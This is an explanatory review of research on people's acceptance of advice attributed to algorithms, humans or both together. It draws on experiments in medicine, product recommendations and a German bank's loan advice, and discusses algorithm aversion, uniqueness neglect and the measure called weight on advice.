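# Presenting algorithmic advice as the joint work of a human and an algorithm

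## What it means to attribute advice to a human and an algorithm together

Algorithms produce advice in medicine, banking, shopping and many other fields, but some people follow advice less readily once they learn that it came from an algorithm. Hospitals, companies and publishers can respond by naming a person alongside the algorithm, such as a doctor who read the software's output, a banker who ran the model or an editor who checked the draft.

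Suppose a patient sends a clinic a photograph of a mole and is advised to have it removed. The clinic's staff can attribute this advice in at least four ways without changing its wording. They can tell the patient that the assessment came from an algorithm, from a dermatologist, from a dermatologist with the help of an algorithm, or from an algorithm whose result a dermatologist checked.

Naming the dermatologist and the algorithm together is a hybrid attribution. The advice-taker, the person who receives the advice and decides whether to follow it, hears that both a human and an algorithm produced or checked it. Hybrids differ in who makes the judgment. An algorithm-assisted expert makes it herself, using the algorithm's output as one input. With a human-reviewed algorithm, the algorithm makes the judgment and a human checks or may revise it. Any revision is an override. Passive oversight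 is a weaker arrangement in which a human watches the algorithm work but takes no part in the individual decision.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means relying less on advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is as good as or better than a human's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave that name to the opposite tendency, relying more on advice because it comes from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw a suggestion of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the suggestion came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. People moved 45% of the way toward the suggestion when they thought an algorithm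 had made it, and 30% of the way when they thought other people had. The true weight was 164 pounds, so the people who relied more on the suggestion did better.

Logg and her co-authors asked 119 academics to predict the outcome of a similar experiment about romantic attraction. On average, the academics predicted that participants would show aversion to the algorithm's advice, but the participants had shown appreciation for it.

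How people respond to algorithmic advice depends a lot on which human the algorithm is compared with. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that studies reporting aversion to algorithms had usually compared the algorithm with a doctor or another expert, while studies reporting appreciation had compared it with "other people" or fellow participants. They ran three experiments in which only the descriptions of the advisers changed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered a numerical question, saw a suggestion and answered again. The suggestion was always the worker's own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so the human and algorithmic advice did not differ in substance.

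In Hou and Jung's first experiment, the advisers were an "AI" and another Mechanical Turk worker, each with a good record on the task. Participants moved 57% of the way toward the AI's suggestions and 45% of the way toward the worker's. The second experiment replaced the worker with a group of experienced experts, and the AI with an algorithm built from several workers' answers. This time participants moved further toward the humans' suggestions (58%) than the algorithm's (45%). The third experiment used six descriptions of the adviser. Participants moved 69% of the way toward the suggestions of the experts, 61% for the AI, 56% for a computer, 51% for the algorithm built from workers' answers, 44% for a randomly picked person and 41% for a fellow worker. A researcher who compared only the AI with the fellow worker would have reported algorithm appreciation, while one who compared only the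 algorithm built from workers' answers with the experts would have reported aversion.

Hou and Jung attributed these differences largely to how competent each adviser seemed. Their samples were small because most recruits failed the attention checks or gave unusable answers, leaving 47 of 120 people in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. The reversal is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Still, the three human descriptions in the last experiment differed more from one another than the three algorithmic ones did, so advice attributed to a specialist may have quite different effects from advice attributed to an unnamed member of staff.

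Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reach similar conclusions. They usually express a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies. It found appreciation (*d* = 0.27) where people think AI is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and aversion (*d* = −0.50) everywhere else. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people favour AI for forecasting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI has matched or beaten humans at that diagnosis. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a mild average aversion (*d* = −0.21) over two decades of experiments with consumers. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero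 in the most recent years, and where there is none, naming a human alongside the algorithm cannot reduce it.

### What people are told and what the human did

The label is what the advice-taker is told about the source of the advice, and production is what the human and the algorithm actually did. The two are easy to confuse, but either can change without the other. There are four combinations, because advice may or may not be produced jointly and may or may not be labeled as joint.

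| | A human shaped the advice or could have changed it | No human could realistically have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The label names a human and an algorithm** | True hybrid | Nominal human |
| **The label names only one of them** | Undisclosed hybrid | Pure algorithm |

A true hybrid does not require a human to read the algorithm's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a human and an AI judge the same case independently, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. The label "human and AI together" would fit both this procedure and the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation. But the tie-breaking procedure was more accurate in every dataset they examined, because people are not good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect.

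The clothing company Stitch Fix comes close to an undisclosed hybrid. According to Logg and her co-authors, it uses both algorithms and human judgment to pick clothes, but includes a personal note from a stylist in each shipment to draw attention to the human part.

Human involvement is nominal when the named person has too little time, information, authority or incentive to change the result, as when a doctor signs a decision without opening the patient's file. Passive oversight can also be nominal, since a person who monitors a system for general faults may do useful work without contributing to the particular piece of advice that carries the label. With a pure algorithm, no human takes part and the advice-taker is told only about the algorithm.

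A label can change how people receive advice without improving the advice itself. To isolate this effect, experimenters keep the text fixed and vary the attribution. In the design of *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants read financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, with correct labels, no labels or wrong labels depending on their group. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the quality of AI advice about half a standard deviation higher (*d* = 0.47) under an "Expert" label than with no label. Relabelling the expert advice made comparatively little difference. These labels named a human source, not a human and an algorithm together, but the results show that attribution alone can raise ratings of identical advice.

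### Better than the algorithm, or as good as the human

A claim that hybrid attribution "works" can mean that people accept hybrid advice more readily than advice from the algorithm alone, or that they accept it as readily as advice from the human alone. A company that sends out automated advice and is considering adding a human reviewer needs the comparison with the algorithm. The comparison with the human is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to tell her patients that she uses software.

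Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans reader comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and told each group something different about who had written the comments. In fact, humans had written every comment with AI assistance. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the logic of each comment and, at the end, their trust in the commenter.

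| Label | Trust in the commenter | Rated logic of the flawed comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Participants trusted advice labeled "Human with AI assistance" clearly more than advice labeled "AI". The difference between "AI with human assistance" and "AI" (3.06 versus 2.93) was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants trusted the AI-led hybrid much less than advice labeled as human. The human-led hybrid scored 0.30 lower than the human label. That gap was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two are equal, because a study with about 100 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

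The order of the words in the label evidently mattered. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that an AI had polished a human's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a human had refined an AI's ideas. This is close to the difference between an algorithm-assisted expert and a human-reviewed algorithm, so a result for one may not carry over to the other.

The last column of the table shows a more worrying result. Participants rated the sound comments about the same under every label, but they rated the flawed comments more than three-quarters of a point higher under a human-led label than under the AI label.

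Many studies compare the hybrid with only the human or only the algorithm. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged a doctor who was described either as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or with no mention of AI. The hybrid did worse than the human. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points for the doctor with no mention of AI, 3.32 for the one who used it for administration, and about 3.15 for those who used it for diagnosis or treatment. But nobody judged an algorithm working alone, so patients may still prefer all of these doctors to the software. Other medical studies disagree about how the hybrid compares with the human. The review of earlier work in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* lists some experiments in which patients accepted hybrid and physician-only decisions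 equally, and others in which disclosing the AI lowered their opinion of the doctor. Studies comparing the hybrid with the algorithm also conflict, since in some of them a human reviewer did not help.

### How researchers measure advice-taking

The simplest method is to ask people how much they trust the advice or how good they think it is. Ratings are easy to collect, but they can differ from behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92), but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were about £26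 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a human and £30 without advice.

There was little reason for donations to differ, because when the advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot and the humans suggested almost the same one, about £36 or £37. The ratings also reflect more than the label, since the chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, which weakens the comparison as a test of attribution.

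Measuring people's choices comes closer to measuring their behaviour. In another experiment by Logg and her co-authors, 39 of 52 people chose advice from an algorithm over advice from another participant. The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the person's own estimate. People's choice of adviser also doesn't show how far they will follow the advice.

Researchers can also count how often a person's final decision agrees with the advice. Choice and agreement both measure uptake, which is how often people choose or follow advice, whether or not it is right. But agreement can overstate uptake, because it also counts people who would have made the same decision without the advice.

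To get around this, experimenters ask for an estimate before the advice as well as after it. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a person first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120. She moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 20/40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. The percentages from the experiments by Logg and by Hou and Jung are averages of this weight.

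People generally give advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues note that someone who wants to be accurate and hears from one randomly chosen person should usually average that person's estimate with their own, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward it. A low weight on an algorithm's advice therefore doesn't prove algorithm aversion. To show aversion, researchers must compare that weight with the weight people give equally good human advice, and sometimes the two barely differ. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) includes data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022, in which people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labeled as human or AI.

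The measure needs numerical answers and is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. When the two are close, it becomes erratic. For example, a person who goes from 100 to 105 after the advice 102 gets a weight of 2.5. Logg and her co-authors set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Hou and Jung excluded participants with extreme values, and kept the advice at a similar distance from everyone's first answer so that it would not seem more outlandish to some people than to others. A high weight also doesn't mean a better answer. If the true figure in the example is 90, the person who moved from 100 to 120 would have done better to ignore the advice.

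### Letting the advice-taker adjust the algorithm

A different remedy for algorithm aversion, often discussed alongside this one, is to let the advice-takers themselves change the algorithm's output, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) did in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They use "algorithm aversion" more narrowly, to mean people's failure to use an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect. Their participants forecast high-school students' scores on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. All knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

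When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. In a second study, the size of the permitted change hardly affected this choice. The model was chosen by 71% of participants who could adjust its forecasts by 10 percentiles, 71% of those who could adjust them by 5, and 68% of those who could adjust them by 2, compared with 47% of those who could not adjust them. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

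This is not evidence for hybrid attribution, because Dietvorst and his co-authors gave control to the person who had to live with the forecast. A patient who hears that a dermatologist checked the algorithm's result gets no control, and has to trust that the dermatologist, a stranger, used hers well. The appeal of adjusting may also not be specific to algorithms. In their supplementary study, people were more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant with no expertise if they could modify those forecasts.

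## Medical care and product recommendations: studies in which human involvement removed resistance

The best-known evidence for hybrid attribution comes from experiments on medical care. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reported that people were reluctant to use care from an AI, but not when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it. Longoni and Luca Cian later found the same pattern in product recommendations. In both cases people accepted the hybrid about as readily as a human working alone, which is a stronger result than preferring the hybrid to the algorithm alone.

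### Resistance to medical AI

Studies 1 to 4 showed the reluctance. People were less likely to take up care from an AI than from a comparable human (study 1), and they would pay more to switch from an AI to a human than to switch the other way (study 2). When they compared two providers side by side, their preference for the one with the better record was weaker if it was a machine (studies 3A to 3C). When they chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price, they were less likely to choose a provider if it was a machine (study 4). In studies 5 to 8, the researchers looked for the reason. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique (study 5), and the worry that an AI would overlook their uniqueness helped to explain it statistically (study 6). The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised (study 7), and when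 the patient was somebody else (study 8).

In Study 9, a human provider made the decision and the AI only supported it, so the provider was an algorithm-assisted expert. People were no longer more reluctant to use the AI than to use a comparable human. But they were responding to a description of a provider, and no doctor examined anyone's case, so the result can't show whether a doctor with an AI makes better decisions than the AI alone.

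### Uniqueness neglect

Longoni and colleagues call the worry behind this resistance uniqueness neglect, the belief that an AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances.

The patient who sent the clinic a photograph of her mole may know that the software is right about most moles and still doubt that it is right about hers, because the mole sits over an old scar or because three of her relatives have had melanoma. A good average record doesn't answer this worry, since she thinks she is an exception. A dermatologist who makes the decision should reassure her, because the dermatologist can notice the scar, ask about the relatives and depart from the algorithm's output. If the theory is right, passive oversight should reassure her much less, because a person who only monitors the software for faults isn't looking at her in particular.

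Study 8 fits this theory well. People who see themselves as exceptions, and strangers as closer to the average, have less reason to object when an AI treats a stranger. Study 7 also fits. Presenting the AI's care as personalised also removed the resistance, without involving a doctor, which counts against reading study 9 as proof that patients need one.

Two of the same researchers, Longoni and Morewedge, have since added another explanation with Cadario. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, they report five experiments with 2,699 people. They trace resistance partly to the feeling that an algorithm is a black box, and partly to people overestimating how well they understand doctors' decisions. On this view, a doctor's name could reassure patients even if the doctor explains nothing, because patients already believe they know roughly how doctors think.

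Both explanations predict the result of study 9, so that result does not show which is correct, but they have different implications for a clinic. If patients worry about uniqueness neglect, they want a doctor with the time and authority to treat them as individuals. If they are under an illusion about how doctors decide, a doctor's signature may be enough to remove their resistance.

### Does better accuracy make up for the missing doctor?

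Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) admired the experiments but argued that some key statements in the 2019 paper could easily leave the impression that patients resist an AI even when it is more accurate than the human. The data from studies 3A to 3C contradict that impression.

In those studies, participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. The first provider was always human, and the second was either another human or a computer. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers meant a preference for the second provider. They preferred a human to an equally accurate computer, but leaned toward the computer when it was more accurate. Across six comparisons in which the computer was more accurate, three with a small advantage and three with a large one, the average answer ranged from 4.64 to 5.97.

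The 2019 paper had stressed a different comparison in the same data. People also preferred a superior human to an inferior one, and that preference was stronger than their preference for a superior machine. Both observations are correct, because people are less willing to choose a provider that is a machine, but a large enough advantage in accuracy offsets this reluctance.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge said much the same in their 2020 reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*. They denied ever claiming that people always reject medical AI. They had always meant resistance to be one attribute among several in a compensatory decision, where a strength in one attribute can make up for a weakness in another. They pointed to study 4, where accuracy was 81, 84 or 87% and the price was $20, $40 or $60. From people's choices, they calculated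 how strongly each attribute influenced the decision. The type of provider had the most influence (an average utility of −29.78 for the machine), accuracy had slightly less (26.54) and price had much less (−2.24). The scores for provider type varied widely between people (standard deviation 52.23), so a fair number of participants probably preferred the machine.

Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification but were not satisfied with study 4 as evidence. Each participant had judged only 7 of the 18 possible combinations of type, accuracy and price, so the study could not directly test whether people preferred a more accurate AI to a less accurate human. Pezzo and Beckstead also showed that other articles had misread the 2019 paper. As far as they knew, none of the more than 25 articles that had cited it mentioned that the resistance depended on equal accuracy, and a few cited it as evidence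 for the opposite.

They argue that, because of uniqueness neglect, showing that an AI is accurate may not overcome patients' resistance to it. An accuracy figure describes how the AI did with other patients, so people who consider themselves exceptions can accept the figure and still deny that it applies to them. Telling patients how good the software is may therefore work least well on those who resist it most, the same people for whom a doctor's involvement should matter most.

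A more recent experiment compared how an AI's performance and a clinician's presence affect people's choice of medical visit. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University conducted it, according to Medical Xpress' *The algorithm will see you now?* (2026). American adults considered mock visits that differed in the AI's performance, whether a clinician was present, whether the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the AI, whether it had national or local certification, and whether its training data were representative. According to MacKenzie, in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still Involved*, the study produced 36,000 observations. A clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, but describing the AI as performing at or above the level of medical specialists had a larger effect. Ana Bracic, one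 of the researchers, told EndoAI (2026) that it was surprising that performance mattered most.

This reverses the order found in study 4, where the type of provider mattered slightly more than accuracy. The reversal may be due more to the options than to the patients, because accuracy in study 4 varied by only six percentage points, and an attribute has less influence on a choice when the options barely differ in it. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two attributes. But the 2026 experiment shows that patients value a clinician's involvement even when they also have information about performance, and that a hospital with excellent software can appeal to them with the software's performance as well as a doctor's name.

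### Later tests of the doctor who uses AI

In *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence*, Soellner and Koenigstorfer (2021) report an experiment much like study 9. They asked 452 Americans to imagine a diagnosis of skin cancer, severe for some and milder for others. Participants then received a treatment recommendation from a doctor, a doctor who used AI, or an automated AI tool, and said whether they intended to follow it. According to HealthExec's *Consumer acceptance of medical AI coming into focus*, people were as willing to follow the doctor who used AI as the doctor alone, and far less willing to follow the AI alone.

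Different researchers also found the main result, but they explained it differently. They argue that a doctor gives patients the sense that a real person is present, which they call social presence, and that this makes patients more willing to comply. AI, in their account, also helps by making the diagnosis seem innovative, so a doctor who uses AI has both advantages. This explanation seems to predict too much, though, because a doctor with both advantages should do better than a doctor with one, and she did only as well. Research on banking offers another explanation, emotional trust, meaning that people feel more secure with a human adviser.

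The most detailed recent test looks at what the doctor uses the AI for. In the two experiments of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, 489 and then 570 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. The visits were a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from an eye scan, and a follow-up for glaucoma. For some participants the software only highlighted features in the images of the retina. For others it also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed. In both versions the doctor determined the final diagnosis and gave the advice. These are the average ratings from the first experiment, on scales from 1 to 7:

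| | Software highlighted features | Software also suggested a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the medical decisions** | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| **Trustworthiness of the provider** | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| **Uniqueness neglect** | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| **Willingness to follow the advice** | 5.62 | 5.42 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. The differences were also fairly small, and both groups trusted the decisions reasonably well. Still, people worried more when the software had suggested an answer first, even though a doctor made every decision. This is a problem for the simplest reading of study 9, in which patients stop worrying about uniqueness neglect once a doctor makes the decision.

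The second experiment suggests why. The doctor either looked at the images and the AI's output together or formed an opinion from the images before turning to the AI. Participants again gave lower ratings to the version in which the software suggested a diagnosis, but only when the doctor looked at the images and output together. In their written comments, participants worried that a wrong answer from the AI would bias the doctor's judgment. They seem to have cared less about who made the final decision than about whether the doctor had really thought about the case.

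Other medical results are less encouraging for hybrids. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, participants saw doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic than doctors whose descriptions didn't mention AI. An experiment with labels on online medical advice found no benefit from adding a doctor to the AI.

The German experiments deliberately left out disagreement between the doctor and the AI, and participants never learned whether the software had confirmed the doctor's assessment. Madanay and colleagues (2025) studied patients' reactions to a radiologist who disagreed with an AI. Their results suggest that radiologists who recommend less testing than the AI may lose patients' confidence, while those who recommend more may not. Patients' reactions also depended partly on whether they generally preferred more or less medical care.

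A human reviewer is useful largely because she can disagree with the AI. If patients think less of a radiologist who cancels a test the AI recommended, she has a reason to let the test go ahead even when she considers it unnecessary. Patients who like having a doctor check the AI may still dislike some of her overrides.

### Practical products and pleasurable ones

When people shop, their resistance to algorithms depends on what they want from the product. In *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, Longoni and Cian (2022) distinguish utilitarian (practical) qualities from hedonic ones, which relate to pleasure and the senses. A snow shovel is mostly utilitarian and a fashionable scarf mostly hedonic. The researchers found that people prefer an AI's recommendation when utilitarian qualities matter most and a human's when hedonic qualities do, a pattern they named the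 word-of-machine effect.

Darden, the business school where Cian teaches, reports that when participants in an experiment thought about a home as a practical investment, 60% chose the one an algorithm had selected. When they thought about how much fun it would be to live there, 76% chose the one a human estate agent had suggested.

In *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, Longoni and Cian describe an experiment in which participants ate one of two identical chocolate cakes and heard that either an AI or a human had selected its ingredients. They rated the AI's cake as less tasty but healthier. Longoni and Cian see no good reason to believe that AI is worse at matters of taste, since AI systems already choose flower arrangements and create new flavours for food companies.

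The worry about uniqueness also appeared in study 5, where people who wanted a recommendation matched to their unique preferences favoured the human even for practical purchases. They would otherwise have favoured the AI for those purchases.

In Study 6, participants learned that an AI had narrowed down a selection of chocolate bars and that a human chocolatier had then chosen which one to recommend. Longoni and Cian call this augmented intelligence, meaning AI that supports a human rather than replacing one. In the terms used for medicine, the chocolatier is an algorithm-assisted expert. Among people choosing for pleasure, this hybrid did as well as a human recommender.

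Choosing the wrong chocolate bar does little harm, so this result may not carry over to decisions with serious consequences. Chocolate also differs from medicine in that the label itself may improve the product. The cake experiment suggests that people enjoy food more when they believe a human was responsible for it. If a hybrid label has the same effect, which study 6 did not test, it makes the chocolate slightly better for the person eating it, even if the chocolatier adds nothing to the choice. Labeling a diagnosis as partly human doesn't change whether the mole is malignant.

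### From deciding to signing off

The practical advice drawn from these studies involves less human input than the studies themselves did. Longoni and Cian suggest that companies selling hedonic products let an AI generate an initial recommendation on which, in words Darden quotes from their paper, "a human then 'signs off.'" In study 6, though, the chocolatier picked from a shortlist supplied by the AI. Amazon's Personal Shopper service worked similarly when Longoni and Cian described it, with a human stylist choosing clothes from a selection an AI had assembled.

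Later accounts of the medical research show the same shift, from an expert assisted by an algorithm to an algorithm reviewed by a human. In Study 9, a human provider made the decision with support from an AI. Looking back on the study in 2020, Longoni and colleagues wrote that participants had been happy to use AI providers under "human oversight of their decisions", which makes the AI the one deciding. In NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, Bonezzi likewise advised enlisting doctors "to verify and endorse the recommendations of AI providers".

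People may respond differently to the two arrangements. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, only the human-led hybrid was clearly trusted more than the AI. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer the arrangement with less human involvement, since approving a finished recommendation takes less of an expert's time than making one. A chocolatier who has to pick one bar from a shortlist must give the bars some thought, but could approve a recommended bar without looking at it. The customer would see the same label either way.

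## Investment advice from a banker who used an algorithm

Most participants in the medical studies imagined an illness and said what they would do. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers of a large German savings bank advice on real loans and paid some of the customers according to their choices. The bank's advisers produced part of that advice with the help of an algorithm, so the study covers both what the advisers contributed and how customers reacted to hearing that they were involved.

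The bank was considering a new product that would let customers invest in personal loans. For each loan, customers saw the amount, duration, interest rate and monthly instalment, along with the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. They then decided whether to invest €100 or keep it. One borrower, a truck driver with an income of €35,000, wanted €12,600 for five years at 22% interest to pay off credit card debts. Anyone who invested in this loan would end up with about €270 if the driver repaid it and nothing if the driver defaulted.

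### How the bankers and the algorithm produced the advice

Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict from the same seven facts whether a borrower would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans they had held back for testing. They converted each predicted chance of default into one of seven risk levels, and had the AI recommend investing whenever the expected payoff was higher than the €100 a customer could keep.

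Next, 27 experienced bankers judged ten loans each from a set of 24. They chose a risk level and made a recommendation, saw the AI's risk level, and then did both again. The researchers hid the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would think about the loan instead of accepting a yes or no. Each banker could earn €10 for a correct recommendation from the first round and another €10 for one from the second. The bankers had the final say, so they were algorithm-assisted experts.

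The bankers used the AI's output without simply copying it. Their recommendations matched the AI's on about 59% of loans before they saw its risk level and on 70% afterwards. In a talk on *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* two years before the final paper, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported that seeing the AI's output could make the bankers more accurate, but not more accurate than the AI. The bankers' final recommendations were right three percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.23).

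The bankers departed from the AI's advice on 30% of the loans and were about as accurate as the AI overall. Each loan posed a yes-or-no question, so one of the two was right whenever they disagreed, and the bankers must have been right in roughly half of those cases. They did better than experts in some other fields, whose changes have lowered accuracy, but their record gave customers no reason to prefer their advice to the AI's. With only 27 bankers, the study could also have missed a small loss of accuracy.

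### What the customers saw

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches of the bank. Each customer decided on the same ten loans twice, before and after seeing advice. A lottery then picked at least a tenth of the participants, who were paid the outcome of one of their twenty decisions. Yang and colleagues excluded seven people who gave the same answers for every loan, which left 130.

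The researchers assigned the labels at random. One group of 45 customers read that the advice came from an AI. Another 42 read that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and always made the final decision. The remaining 43 received the same advice as this hybrid group but read only about the bank manager, so their advice was an undisclosed hybrid.

The hybrid description said that one manager had given the advice, which was not quite accurate. For each loan, the researchers used the most frequent answer among the bankers who had judged it, about eleven on average. They did this partly because the bank wanted everyone in a group to get identical advice, and partly to avoid passing on one banker's unusual opinion. The most frequent answer is usually less erratic than a single person's, so customers who relied on one banker might receive worse advice than these customers did.

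The ten loans turned out as follows, with risk levels from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high):

| Loan | AI | Bankers with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk 6, don't invest | Risk 5, don't invest | Repaid |
| 2 | Risk 2, invest | Risk 2, invest | Repaid |
| 3 | Risk 1, invest | Risk 1, invest | Repaid |
| 4 | Risk 3, invest | Risk 4, invest | Repaid |
| 5 | Risk 3, invest | Risk 5, invest | Defaulted |
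| 6 | Risk 6, don't invest | Risk 6, don't invest | Defaulted |
| 7 | Risk 5, don't invest | Risk 5, don't invest | Defaulted |
| 8 | Risk 4, invest | Risk 5, don't invest | Repaid |
| 9 | Risk 5, don't invest | Risk 4, invest | Repaid |
| 10 | Risk 2, invest | Risk 5, invest | Repaid |

The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans, and they gave identical advice on loans 2, 3, 6 (the truck driver's) and 7. Advice from both sources had the same format, a risk level and a yes or no, so writing style could not influence the bank's customers. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, by contrast, people preferred financial advice written in an expert's style even when it had no source label.

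### Customers followed the banker more than the AI

The fairest comparison uses the four loans with identical advice. When customers thought the advice came from a banker with an AI, their agreement with it rose about 14 points, from 65.5% before they saw it to 79.2% in their final choices. When they thought it came from an AI alone, agreement did not rise (68.9% before and 68.3% after), even though the advice was correct on all four loans.

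Yang and colleagues also ran a regression to adjust for other differences between customers and decisions, such as age, attitude to risk and whether the customer's first choice already matched the advice. The estimated effect of the hybrid label was 15.5 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because the comparison includes only 87 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 24.5 points. The effect was 21.3 points on loans with an advised risk level above 4, and 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant, on the safer loans.

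Customers agreed with the advice 5.4 points less often under the hybrid label than under the "human" label. This difference was not significant either, but the data are compatible with anything from the hybrid label doing 13 points worse to it doing 2 points better. The hybrid label clearly did better than the algorithm label, and may or may not have done as well as the human one. Bankers and AI had also produced the "human" advice together, so the experiment can't show whether advice from bankers who had never seen the AI would have been better or worse.

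### The estimates depend on four loans

The regression includes all ten loans, but its estimate of the label's effect comes from the four with identical advice. Yang and colleagues gave each combination of loan and advice its own baseline to separate the effect of a label from the effect of different advice. On the other six loans, all the customers who saw a given version of the advice also saw the same label, so the regression cannot separate the label's effect from the baseline. Those loans only help estimate the adjustments for other factors.

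The results for riskier and safer loans are weaker still, because each depends on two loans. The advice was not to invest in the riskier pair (loans 6 and 7) and to invest in the safer pair (loans 2 and 3). Customers may listen to a banker more when a decision is risky or when she warns them against something, and this comparison cannot separate the two. The gap between 21.3 and 9.4 points could also be due to chance.

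The same four loans explain the hybrid group's higher payoffs, which Yang and colleagues report were about 45% above the AI group's. The advice on these loans was right every time, so customers who agreed with it more often were bound to do better. Most of the gain came from loans 6 and 7, where following the advice meant keeping €100 instead of losing it.

The 45% comes from the logarithm of the payoff plus one, so it doesn't mean that customers had 45% more money. On that scale, €0 becomes 0, €100 becomes 4.6 and €231 becomes 5.4, so avoiding a default counts more than five times as much as picking the most profitable loan. In euros, a 21.3-point increase in agreement would save customers about €21 per loan on loans 6 and 7, and a 9.4-point increase would earn them about €2 per loan on loans 2 and 3.

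HEC Paris (2025), the business school where two of the researchers work, said in a press release that clients who received hybrid advice "achieved better financial returns". They did do better than clients who received the AI's advice, but it is less clear that the advice itself improved returns. Across all three groups and all ten loans, the average payoff was €115.2 for the choices customers made before seeing the advice and €110.8 for those they made afterwards. Both the AI and the bankers had warned against loan 1, which would have turned €100 into €231. Ignoring the advice and investing in every loan would have returned an average of about €112 per loan, compared with €111 for always following the bankers and €107 for always following the AI.

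Ten loans are too few to judge an adviser by. Payoffs also varied less after the advice, which cautious customers may have preferred. Still, people can follow advice without ending up better off. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, then saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but the researchers detected no difference in return relative to risk.

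### The two routes of persuasion

Yang and colleagues explain the customers' behaviour with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology in which "elaboration" means careful thought about the relevant information. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) distinguish two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people weigh the message's merits, while on the peripheral route they respond instead to a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker. Cues matter more when people lack the motivation or ability to think an argument through, and the changes of mind that cues produce tend to be less durable.

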